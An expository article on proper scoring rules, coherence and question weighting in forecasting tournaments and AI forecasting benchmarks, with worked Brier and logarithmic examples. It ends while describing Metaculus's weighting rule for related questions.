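# How question weighting in multi-question scoring distorts forecaster incentives

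## Proper scoring, honest reports and consistent reports

In a forecasting tournament, people or computer programs assign probabilities to future events, and the organisers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known. AI forecasting benchmarks use the same procedure to measure how well AI systems predict. In both, a forecaster usually gives one probability for each of many questions, and the organisers add or average the scores into a single total. Forecasters who care about the total will submit whatever they expect to raise it. Some ways of combining scores give them reason to report exactly what they believe, but under others they can expect to do better by reporting probabilities that differ from their beliefs, or even by giving answers that contradict one another.

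Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran a tournament of this kind for AI "bots" between January and April 2026. It scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March, and ranked them by the sum of their scores. The prize pool for outside developers was $50,000. The FABench benchmark has a similar design. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave AI agents 287 yes-or-no questions and averaged each agent's scores. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger benchmark, which began with 1,000 questions in every round.

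These contests have become close. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When margins are this small, a scoring scheme that rewards something other than accuracy could determine who wins.

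### One question

A forecaster's *report* is the probability they submit. The report is *honest* if it equals the probability they believe.

The most common score for a yes-or-no question is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better. A perfect report scores 0, a report of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the outcome, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1.

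Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, show with a small calculation why honesty pays under this score. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability 0.6. An honest report of 0.6 brings a penalty of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. By the forecaster's own lights the expected penalty is

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

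If the forecaster instead reports 0.65, the two possible penalties become 0.1225 and 0.4225, and the expectation is

0.6 × 0.1225 + 0.4 × 0.4225 = 0.2425,

which is worse. The same holds for any belief p and any report r, because the expected Brier penalty works out as

p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no report can reduce it. The second part comes from misreporting and is zero only when r = p. It is small for small departures: reporting five percentage points away from one's belief adds 0.0025 to the expected penalty, while the outcome changes the penalty by 0.2. The incentive to be honest is therefore weak, and a modest reward for doing something else can outweigh it.

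A score is *proper* if an honest report, and no other, gives the best expected score. Some authors, including Dawid and Musio (2014) in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call this "strictly proper" and use "proper" for a looser condition, under which other reports may tie with the honest one. The stricter meaning is the useful one here, because a rule that gave every report a score of zero would meet the looser condition without giving anyone a reason to be honest.

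The other standard proper score is the *logarithmic score*, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who was certain and right gets the maximum of 0. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 can expect a score of about −0.673 by reporting it honestly and about −0.678 by reporting 0.65. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, while the worst possible Brier penalty is 1.

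Metaculus ranks forecasters in its tournaments by *peer score*, which is based on the logarithmic score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it as 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and those of everyone else on the same question. A forecaster's own report doesn't affect the others' scores, so subtracting them doesn't change which report is best.

Plausible scores can fail the test. If the penalty is the unsquared distance between report and outcome, the forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 from reporting honestly and 0.47 from reporting 0.65. A report of 1 lowers the expected penalty to 0.40.

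### Many questions

To get from single scores to a total, the organisers multiply each question's score by a number, the *question weight*, and add the results:

total = w₁ × S(r₁, y₁) + w₂ × S(r₂, y₂) + … + wₙ × S(rₙ, yₙ).

Here w is the weight, r the report, y the outcome and S the score. A plain average over 287 questions, as in FABench, gives every question a weight of 1/287. In a Metaculus tournament the usual weight is 1, though Metaculus may change it for questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament. A *fixed weight* is one that the organisers set before anyone forecasts and that neither the outcomes nor the reports can change.

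Questions are correlated when learning the answer to one would change a well-informed person's probability for another. In an example from Karger and colleagues, whether the S&P 500 share index reaches a record high probably has nothing to do with whether Spain wins the next men's football World Cup, but it has a good deal to do with whether the United States enters a recession. With fixed weights and a proper score, a forecaster who wants the best expected total should not adjust their reports to allow for such a correlation or hedge one report against the other.

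A forecaster answers two equally weighted questions: whether the index will reach a record high this year, and whether the country will avoid a recession. The forecaster believes each event has a probability of 0.6. The table gives the total Brier penalty for each combination of outcomes, and the probability of that combination both if the events are independent and if they tend to happen together.

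| Outcome | Penalty, reporting 0.6 twice | Penalty, reporting 0.65 twice | Probability if independent | Probability if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Yes | 0.32 | 0.245 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Exactly one Yes | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Both No | 0.72 | 0.845 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected total | | | 0.48 for honest reports, 0.485 for shaded ones | 0.48 for honest reports, 0.485 for shaded ones |

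The expected totals are identical in the last two columns. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, whether or not the things being summed are related, so the expected total splits into one piece per question:

wᵢ × [pᵢ × S(rᵢ, Yes) + (1 − pᵢ) × S(rᵢ, No)].

Each piece contains one report and the forecaster's belief about that one question. The probability that two events happen together appears nowhere. The forecaster can therefore deal with the questions one at a time, and on each of them a proper score makes the honest report best. A larger weight raises the stakes without moving the best report: if the recession question counted three times as much, shading that answer by five points would cost 0.0075 instead of 0.0025, and 0.6 would still be the right thing to submit. (A weight of zero would remove the incentive altogether, so the weights have to be positive.)

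Correlation still affects what a forecaster ought to believe. Someone who learns that a recession has begun should revise their probability of a record high, and their honest report changes accordingly. Correlation also affects the spread of the total. In the example, the standard deviation of the total penalty for honest reports is about 0.14 when the events are independent and 0.17 when they are correlated, because one surprise about the economy raises both penalties. The difference matters to a forecaster who needs an unusually good total, but not to one who cares only about the expected total.

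The mathematics behind this is standard. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) treat the weighted sum as one of two basic ways to build new proper scores from existing ones in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, and Dawid and Musio remark that a sum of this form "localises the problem" to its parts. However, as Pic and colleagues stress, scores on single variables cannot detect the dependence between them. Two forecasters who each give two events a probability of 0.6 receive the same total, even if one thinks the events are unconnected and the other thinks they nearly always occur together.

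### Logical links

Some questions are logically linked, which rules out certain combinations of reports. Correlation only makes some combinations unwise. For example, a forecaster may put 0.9 on a record high and 0.9 on a recession without contradiction, however odd the combination looks. A set of reports is *coherent* if a single probability distribution could produce all of them.

The simplest link between events is *entailment*, where one event cannot happen without another. A treaty that enters into force by the end of 2027 has also done so by the end of 2028, so the report for 2027 must not exceed the report for 2028. Questions like these, in which each event entails the next, are *nested*. Reports of 0.6 for 2027 and 0.9 for 2028 are coherent because they fit a distribution with probability 0.6 on entry by the end of 2027, 0.3 on entry during 2028 and 0.1 on no entry by the end of 2028.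 Reports of 0.95 and 0.55 are incoherent because they would require a probability of −0.4 for entry during 2028.

If outcomes are exclusive, meaning at most one can happen, their probabilities can add up to no more than 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI forecaster that puts both the Democrats and the Republicans at 60% to win the same presidential election. Anyone who could trade with the forecaster at those prices could sell it two bets, one on each party, that each cost 60 cents and pay $1 if that party wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

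A conjunction is the event that two things both happen. Its probability cannot exceed that of either component, and if both components are likely, it also has a lower limit because they must overlap. With 0.6 on a record high and 0.6 on no recession, the probability of both must lie between 0.2 and 0.6. It is 0.36 under the independent view in the table and 0.50 under the correlated view, and both are coherent. A question about the conjunction therefore reveals a belief about correlation that the two separate questions don't. For half of the 1,000 questions in the original design of ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues paired ordinary questions and asked the AI systems for the probability of every combination of answers.

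These links do not affect the argument about the expected total. The total still splits into one part per question, and the best report on each question is still the honest one. If the forecaster's beliefs are coherent, honest reports will be coherent too, so the organisers do not need to check or enforce coherence. Coherent reports are not necessarily honest, though, because a forecaster can misreport every answer without introducing a contradiction.

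An incoherent set of reports does not prove that a forecaster was gaming the score, because the forecaster's beliefs may themselves be incoherent or noisy. Paleka and colleagues note that an election model might give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, which is hardly a reason to discard the model, so they designed their measures of inconsistency to grow smoothly with its size. Predd and colleagues proved that, under a plain sum of proper scores, for any incoherent set of reports there is a coherent set that would have scored better however events turned out. So if a forecaster with coherent beliefs can gain by giving incoherent reports, the scoring scheme is at fault.

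### Three conditions

The case for honesty on every question rests on three conditions:

1. The score on each question is proper.
2. The weights are fixed.
3. The forecaster wants a high expected total, rather than a win.

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy on each question, and weights that don't depend on outcomes or reports keep it that way. If a question counts for more when the answer is Yes than when it is No, the weight changes the balance between the two penalties that made the score proper. If weights depend on reports, a report on one question can change how much another contributes to the total score. Metaculus applies the same principle when it averages a forecaster's score over time on a single question. It says each day should have the same weight, or the weights should at least "be decided in advance".

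The third condition concerns the forecaster's aims, which organisers influence through what they publish and what they pay for. Multiplying the total score by a positive constant or adding a fixed amount does no harm, but most other transformations can. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) concludes that a weather forecaster's bonus must be proportional to the score and must not start at a threshold.

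Transforming a proper score to make it easier to read can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. ForecastBench and FABench both publish a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average Brier score), so that higher numbers are better and constant reports of 0.5 earn 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described the index as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. With only one question, the square root of the Brier score is the absolute distance between report and outcome, which gives forecasters an incentive to push their reports towards 0 or 1. This incentive weakens as the number of independent questions grows. In the paper's simulation of ten questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the report that maximises the expected index is already very close to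 70%.

That reassurance depends on the questions being independent. If all ten depend on the same event, they behave like one question, and a forecaster who gives the event a probability of 0.7 expects an index of 58 from reporting 0.7 throughout and 70 from reporting 1 throughout. Correlation does no harm when the forecaster wants to maximize the expected total, but it matters greatly when the goal is a nonlinear function of that total. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score, so the distortion affects only those trying to maximize the expected index itself. A prize for first place makes the goal much more nonlinear, because a good total just short of the top earns nothing extra.

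## Choosing the score for each question

The expected total is a sum with one term per question, so a flaw in how one question is scored also affects the total. An improper score can lead forecasters to exaggerate or hedge. When questions are linked, it can also lead forecasters to give answers that contradict one another, because those answers can have a higher expected total than any consistent set.

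### Absolute error

Suppose three candidates are running for an office and one of them must win. A tournament asks a separate yes-or-no question about each, and a forecaster believes their chances are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The penalty on each question is again the unsquared distance between report and outcome, known as *absolute error*. For a belief p and a report r, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p).

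This expected penalty is linear in r and rises with r when p is below one half, so the best report is then 0. All three candidates are below one half, so the forecaster should report 0 for each, despite knowing that one will win. The total expected penalty is then 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 1.00, compared with 0.48 + 0.455 + 0.375 = 1.31 for honest reports.

Reporting zero on all three questions gives a penalty of exactly 1 whoever wins, while honest reports give 1.20, 1.30 or 1.50, depending on the winner. The zeros also have a lower expected penalty than any coherent set of reports. If the three reports add up to 1, the penalty is twice the difference between 1 and the report for the winner, so the best coherent choice is to put everything on the favourite, for an expected penalty of 1.20.

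Philosophers who study the accuracy of beliefs know this problem well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives an example with three equally likely possibilities. Reporting one third for each gives a total absolute error of 4/3 whichever is true, while reporting zero for each gives a total of 1. Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* uses a fair die. Someone who gives a probability of 5/6 to each of the six statements "face 1 will not come up", "face 2 will not come up" and so on can expect a smaller error by being certain of all six, although one must be false. Some philosophers have nonetheless defended absolute error as a measure of how good a person's beliefs are. Even if they are right, it is a poor choice for a contest, because forecasters choose their reports with the score in mind.

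Joyce also works out what happens when the penalty is the distance raised to some other power z. For z above 1, the best report is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ), where k = 1/(z − 1),

and this equals p for every belief only if z = 2. Cubing the distance makes the best reports in the three-way race about 0.449, 0.423 and 0.366, which add up to 1.24. With an exponent of 1.5 they add up to 0.63.

The chapter *Scoring rules* uses this sensitivity to object to a well-known argument that accuracy alone requires beliefs to be coherent. Changing the exponent from 2 to 1.99 or 2.01 undoes the proof, so the conclusion seems to depend mostly on the choice of score. That is a fair criticism of the philosophical argument, but it should matter much less to a tournament organiser, who squares the distance because squaring rewards honest reports. A slightly wrong exponent does little damage to that incentive. At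 2.01, the best reports in the race add up to 1.004 instead of 1.

### Right-or-wrong accuracy

Another common measure is *accuracy*, the share of questions the forecaster got right, where a report of 0.5 or more counts as Yes and a lower one as No. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of AI forecasts on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, points out that 0.55 and 0.95 then count as the same prediction.

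A forecaster answers Yes or No on whether each of two independent events will happen and whether both will. Each event has a probability of 0.7, so the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the best answers are Yes, Yes and No. These answers cannot all be right, so the forecaster has no chance of a perfect score, but the expected number of correct answers is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.51 = 1.91, compared with 1.89 for answering Yes three times, the best consistent choice.

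If forecasters submit probabilities, the honest reports of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.49 also earn 1.91, because they fall on the same sides of one half. The incoherent reports of 1, 1 and 0 earn 1.91 too. Accuracy therefore does not penalise honesty as absolute error does, but it gives forecasters no reason to prefer honest reports to any others on the same sides. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that accuracy may be useful as a sanity check but should never be the primary metric for yes-or-no questions. It names three papers, by Zou and co-authors (2022), Halawi and co-authors (2024) and Hsieh and co-authors (2024), that report accuracy among other metrics.

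Recent papers still score forecasts by accuracy. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment for testing and training AI forecasters, counts an answer as correct if the outcome given the highest probability occurs, and splits the credit when outcomes tie. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a method for training such forecasters, reports an 8.9-point gain in accuracy on Forecast-Dojo and a fall in the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. *WorldReasoner* (2026) also reports accuracy, with the usual cut-off of 0.5 for yes-or-no questions. All three also publish Brier scores, in some cases with logarithmic scores, so readers do not have to rely on accuracy alone. However, WorldReasoner omits both scores for questions about quantities and dates. It counts an interval forecast of a quantity as correct if the interval contains the true value, and that rule by itself favours the widest possible interval.

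Asking about the race in a single multiple-choice question prevents contradictory answers, but the score still has to be proper. Forecast-Dojo and AlphaBet add up the squared errors on all the options, so honest forecasts still get the best expected score. WorldReasoner applies the Brier formula only to the confidence in the option the forecaster selects. In the three-way race, selecting the favourite with an honest confidence of 0.40 has an expected penalty of 0.24. Selecting the outsider with a confidence of 0.34 lowers it to about 0.196. The formula is improper here because the forecaster can choose which option it applies to, and low-probability options are easier to score well on.

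### Why proper scores penalise contradiction

Under the Brier score, three zeros in the race still receive a penalty of 1 whoever wins, but three reports of one third now receive only 0.667. This is an instance of a theorem that Predd and colleagues proved for sums of continuous proper scores: for every incoherent set of reports, some coherent set does better in every possible outcome. They also proved that, for any coherent set, no other set does at least as well in every outcome. A score is continuous if a tiny change in the report never makes the penalty jump.

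The proof is easiest to follow as geometry. The reports on two questions are the coordinates of a point in a square, and each combination of answers is a corner, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Logical links between the questions rule out some corners. In the treaty example, let E stand for entry into force by the end of 2027 and F for entry by the end of 2028. E can't happen without F, so the corner (1, 0) is ruled out. The coherent sets of reports are the weighted averages of the remaining corners, where each weight is the probability of that outcome. Here they fill the triangle between (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The same construction works for more questions, with a higher-dimensional cube in place of the square.

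The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecaster's point to the corner that comes true. Suppose the point lies outside the triangle, and move it to the nearest point inside or on the edge. This is called a *projection*. Because the triangle has no dents, the move brings the point closer to all three corners at once. If f is the original point, g its projection and v any possible corner, then

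|v − g|² ≤ |v − f|² − |g − f|².

The forecaster saves at least the squared length of the move, whatever happens.

The other half of the theorem follows from propriety. A coherent set of reports is the honest set for someone whose beliefs match it. If a different set scored at least as well in every outcome, that person could expect to score at least as well by submitting the different set, which a proper score rules out.

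In the example from Predd and colleagues, the forecaster reports 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F. The nearest coherent point has the same report for both events, which is their average, 0.75, when the weights are equal. Moving both reports to 0.75 lowers the total penalty in each of the three possible outcomes, as the middle columns of the table show.

| What happens | 0.95 and 0.55, equal weights | 0.75 and 0.75, equal weights | 0.95 and 0.55, weights 3 and 1 | 0.85 and 0.85, weights 3 and 1 |
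|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both E and F | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| F but not E | 1.105 | 0.625 | 2.91 | 2.19 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.125 | 3.01 | 2.89 |

With equal weights, the smallest improvement is 0.08, the squared length of the move (0.2² + 0.2²). The improvement is much larger if the treaty enters into force during 2028, because each original report is then farther from its question's outcome than the new common value is.

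The last two columns use a weight of 3 on E and 1 on F. Predd and colleagues allow a different proper score for each event, so the theorem also covers fixed positive weights. The common value is now the weighted average, (3 × 0.95 + 0.55)/4 = 0.85. The weights affect which coherent sets of reports score better than the contradictory ones whatever happens. If both events happened, two reports of 0.75 would receive a penalty of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 for the original contradictory reports. An outcome-dependent weight could make the score on a question improper, in which case the guarantee would no longer hold.

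For scores other than the Brier score, the proof replaces squared distance with a *Bregman divergence*, a measure of separation derived from the score. Unlike ordinary distance, the divergence from one point to another can differ from the divergence back, but it obeys the same inequality. Under the logarithmic score, the projection moves both treaty reports to about 0.83. This raises the total score from −0.65 to −0.37 if both events happen, from −3.59 to −1.96 if only F does, and from −3.79 to −3.54 if neither does.

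### Earlier and later versions

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published the Brier case in 1974. Lindley (1990) calls de Finetti's derivation of the rules of probability the simplest available, since it needs only elementary Euclidean geometry. De Finetti already had an argument for coherence based on sure betting losses, like the one in the election example. But according to *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2009), he worried that people might take their opponent's beliefs into account when setting their prices. Using a penalty instead of a bet avoids this problem because there is no opponent.

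In 1982 the statistician Dennis Lindley extended the result to a broad class of scores, including improper ones. As Predd and colleagues describe it, he showed that no alternative beats a set of reports in every outcome if and only if a certain transformation of the set is coherent. Under the cubed distance, for example, the best reports in the race, 0.449, 0.423 and 0.366, are incoherent, but replacing each report r with r²/(r² + (1 − r)²) recovers the beliefs of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. An organiser who knew that everyone was responding perfectly to the score could decode the reports this way, a step that a proper score makes unnecessary.

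Schervish and colleagues extended the theorem to conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a recession if interest rates rise, which count only if the condition is met. They also studied scores that jump. One of their examples adds a penalty of 0.5 to the Brier score whenever the report is on the wrong side of one half, as an organiser might do to reward accuracy as well. The combined score is still proper, so a forecaster with coherent beliefs still gets the best expected score by reporting them honestly. But the jump removes the guarantee that some coherent set of reports will beat any given incoherent set. If a forecaster reports 0.6 for an event and 0.7 for its opposite, no coherent set does at least as well in both outcomes. Reports of 0.55 and 0.65 do better in both, but they are also incoherent.

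The theorem also holds for some totals that are not sums, although the additive version is enough for most tournaments. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, recounts that an announced proof for continuous, non-additive proper scores had flaws and that Nielsen and Pruss later found correct proofs. Pruss then identifies the weakest condition that can replace continuity.

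### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not rule out reports that are coherent but dishonest. A forecaster who believes that E has probability 0.6 and F has probability 0.9 could report 0.75 for both. No other pair of reports has a lower penalty in every outcome, but the forecaster's expected penalty rises from 0.33 to 0.375. The theorem also does not guarantee that coherent forecasters will outrank incoherent ones. If the treaty enters into force in 2027, the contradictory reports of 0.95 and 0.55 receive a penalty of 0.205, while a coherent forecaster who reported 0.1 and 0.2 receives 1.45.

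If a question has a weight of zero, the score gives the forecaster no incentive to make that report consistent with the others. When F has zero weight, the forecaster who reported 0.95 and 0.55 can remove the contradiction by raising the second report to 0.95, but the total penalty stays the same in every outcome. Schervish and colleagues show that this is the only way the result can weaken when a continuous score satisfies just the looser definition of propriety. For any incoherent set of reports, some coherent set either does better in every outcome or ties in every outcome.

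A prize for the best total creates a separate problem. A contradictory set of forecasts still gains nothing, because some coherent set has a better total whatever happens. But the coherent set most likely to win may be far from what the forecaster believes, and the theorem does not rule this out.

An organiser can find a better coherent set before the outcomes are known, because the projection depends only on the reports, the score and the logical links. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes that consistency, unlike accuracy, can be checked without waiting for events. The organiser could therefore correct the reports before scoring them, but this changes the score that forecasters face.

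### Brier or logarithmic

The two standard proper scores, Brier and logarithmic, both satisfy the theorem, so the choice between them depends on other considerations, such as how much each rewards skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% for every coin toss gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who gives 5% for every rare event but lowers the average on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10, which is clearly better, since lower is better. Under the logarithmic score, where higher is better, the two forecasters are much closer. The first averages −0.347, and the second averages −0.338 if the coin-toss forecasts are well calibrated at about 0.82 and 0.18.

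Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, does not solve this problem. Paleka and colleagues describe 100 questions, each asking whether a different cardinal will become pope. Giving every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% to five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else is more informative but less well calibrated. The Brier score correctly ranks the second forecast as better, with a total penalty of about 0.85, compared with 0.99 for the first. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting calibration together with the Brier and logarithmic scores.

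Recording wrong answers causes more trouble for the logarithmic score than for the Brier score. If the organisers record the wrong answer to a random 2% of questions, someone who believes an event has probability 0.999 should report about 0.979, the probability that the organisers will record a Yes. Reporting 0.999 instead adds 0.0004 to the expected Brier penalty and 0.044 to the expected logarithmic penalty, about a hundred times as much.

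Some benchmarks prevent infinite penalties by putting a floor under the probability inside the logarithm, which Forecast-Dojo sets at 0.001. If the floor applies only to the probability of what happened, the score becomes slightly improper, because on a yes-or-no question a forecaster who believes the chance of Yes is below about 0.27% gets a better expected score by reporting zero. The possible gain is tiny, but an organiser who wants to avoid it can refuse reports below 0.001 or above 0.999 and tell forecasters about these limits in advance. Forecasters whose beliefs fall within the limits then do best by reporting them honestly.

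## Setting weights for groups of related questions

Honest reports are the best choice under any fixed positive weights, so organisers can set the weights for other reasons. The weights affect whose skill counts most, how much the total score depends on luck, and which questions forecasters gain most from researching.

### Asking more questions adds weight

Giving every question a weight of 1 is still a choice of weights, because asking the same question three times has the same effect as asking it once with a weight of 3.

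Suppose a tournament has 10 questions about one country's economy and 20 on unrelated subjects. An economist's expected Brier penalty is 0.05 lower than a generalist's on each economic question and 0.02 higher on each of the others. If every question has a weight of 1, the economist's expected total penalty is 0.10 lower. If the 10 economic questions together count as one, the economist's advantage on them shrinks from 0.50 to 0.05, and the generalist's expected total is 0.35 lower.

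Repeated forecasts on one question raise the same issue. In the ACE tournament, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, competitors had to update their forecasts every day. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain that the organisers averaged the daily scores within each question before averaging across questions. A single average over all the daily scores would have given a question open for 180 days about 26 times the influence of one open for a week. (If a question closes as soon as the event happens, its length depends on the outcome, which needs more care.)

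Organisers can also choose to give some kinds of question extra weight. The Autocast competition for AI forecasters had 182 multiple-choice, 356 numerical and 826 true-or-false questions, but its final score was the unweighted sum of one score for each type. matravox (2022) asked why in a post on the competition's forum, *Same weight for each question type?*, and the organisers replied that all three types deserved equal attention.

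### Nested questions

The wording of related questions can change the ranking even when the forecasters' beliefs and the outcome stay the same. Suppose three forecasters predict when a treaty will enter into force, and it does so in 2027. The organisers could ask one question about each of three periods: 2027, 2028, and later or never. Or they could ask two nested questions, whether the treaty will enter into force by the end of 2027 and whether it will by the end of 2028. The table gives the total Brier penalty under each design.

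| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 | Later or never | Penalty, three periods | Penalty, two deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.605 |

A and B tie on the three periods because each gave 0.40 to the right period and 0.60 to a single wrong one. On the deadlines, A reports 0.40 and 1.00, for penalties of 0.36 and 0, while B reports 0.40 twice, for a penalty of 0.36 each time. A does better on the deadlines because it was only a year out. Scoring the deadlines instead of the periods also reverses the order of A and C.

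A little algebra shows the weighting that the deadlines introduce. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the errors on the three periods, each equal to the report minus the outcome. The reports add up to 1 and so do the outcomes, so the errors add up to zero. The penalty on the three periods is

e₁² + e₂² + e₃²,

and the penalty on the two deadlines is

e₁² + (e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₃².

For coherent reports, asking about the two deadlines is therefore the same as asking about the three periods and giving 2028 a weight of zero. Forecasters still have an incentive to be honest about 2028, because their reports for the two deadlines determine the probability they give to entry during that year.

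Meteorologists call the sum over deadlines the *ranked probability score*. It applies to any question with ordered answers, such as ranges of inflation or numbers of seats. For each cut-off between neighbouring answers, the score applies an ordinary Brier penalty to the forecaster's probability of a result at or below the cut-off. Merkle and Hartman describe a version that divides the sum by the number of cut-offs, which would give A 0.18 and B 0.36. The division stops a question with five ordered answers from counting more than a question with two. In the ACE data they analysed, about a fifth of the 76 questions had ordered answers.

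The spacing of the deadlines also affects the penalty. A forecaster who is certain of the wrong date gets a penalty of 1 for every deadline between that date and the true one. With deadlines only at the end of each year, someone certain that the treaty would enter into force in mid-2029 gets a penalty of 2 if it does so in 2027. Adding deadlines at the end of March, June and September 2028 raises the penalty to 5. Dividing by the number of deadlines would limit the question's overall weight, but the added deadlines would still increase the penalty for errors that span 2028 relative to other errors.

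Giving credit for near misses makes sense if people will use the forecasts to plan ahead, but only when the possible answers have an order. In an election, for example, there is no reason to treat one losing candidate as closer to the winner than another.

### The effective number of questions

Related questions also give less information about skill than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose a group has k questions, each score has variance σ², and every pair of scores has correlation r. The variance of their average combines k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

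[kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

An average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r],

which is the group's *effective number* of independent questions. If r is 0, the group counts in full, and if r is 1, it counts as a single question. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8. Adding more questions soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At the same correlation, a hundred questions count as 1.98.

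In the earlier example of share prices reaching a record high and the economy avoiding a recession, the two penalties had a correlation of about 0.58 when the events tended to happen together, so the pair was worth about 1.26 independent questions.

The formula uses the correlation between scores, which can differ from the correlation between outcomes. To compare two forecasters, the organisers need the correlation between the differences in their scores. If the forecasters report a and b on a question with outcome y, the difference between their Brier penalties is

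(a − y)² − (b − y)² = a² − b² − 2y(a − b).

Only the last term depends on the outcome. If two events tend to happen together and one forecaster gives the higher report on both, the two differences tend to move together, so the pair is worth less than two independent questions. If each forecaster instead gives the higher report on one of the events, the differences tend to offset each other, so the pair is worth more than two independent questions.

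For example, Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a particular strain of mpox before 2025. Two forecasters who disagreed about how far the virus would spread were in effect making one large bet. Two forecasters who expected the same overall spread but disagreed about which countries it would reach were making several bets, and the shared risk largely cancelled. No single value of r is right for both pairs. The organisers can't adjust the weights to forecasters' reports without giving up fixed weights, so the best they can do is choose a value that suits typical disagreements.

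Questions whose outcomes strongly influence one another form a *block*. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* introduces a measure called "block correlation" and uses it to prove the first guarantees of accuracy and approximate honesty for competitions with correlated events.

### Three ways to weight a group

Organisers can give every question in a group full weight, count the whole group as one question, or match the group's total weight to its effective number of questions. The third option gives each question a weight of 1/[1 + (k − 1)r].

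Suppose a tournament has 20 independent questions and a group of ten related ones. One forecaster has the same expected advantage over another on every question, and the spread of the score differences is the same throughout. If the group's total weight is W and its effective number is n, the weighted average estimates the advantage as precisely as

(20 + W)² / (20 + W²/n)

independent questions would. The table gives this number for three levels of correlation within the group.

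| Weight of the group | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten (full weight for each question) | 23.1 | 12.0 | 8.1 |
| One | 21.8 | 21.5 | 21.1 |
| Matched to the correlation | 25.3 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| Zero (group left out) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, giving the ten extra questions full weight makes the comparison much worse than leaving them out. The 30-question tournament is then only as informative as 12 independent questions, because a single shared surprise can outweigh the other 20 results. Counting the group as one question works almost as well as matching its weight exactly to the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, however, counting the group as one question loses much of the information it could add, and even full weight works better.

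Organisers rarely know the correlation, but underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. If the true value is 0.5 and they use the weight for 0.1, the tournament is worth 18.1 independent questions instead of 21.8. If the true value is 0.1 and they use the weight for 0.5, it is worth 23.1 instead of 25.3. Organisers should lean towards a low weight when in doubt. A low weight also limits what a forecaster who wants first place can gain by gambling on the group's shared outcome.

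These calculations apply only when the advantage is the same on every question. The economist and the generalist have different strengths, so the group's weight affects both what the total measures and how precisely. In their tournament, the economist beats the generalist only if the economic questions have a combined weight of more than 8. The organisers cannot determine from the correlation between scores whether economic knowledge deserves that much weight.

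### How Metaculus chooses weights

In September 2024, Metaculus published a rule for its AI forecasting tournaments. An independent question has a weight of 1. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a quantity will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each has a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1).

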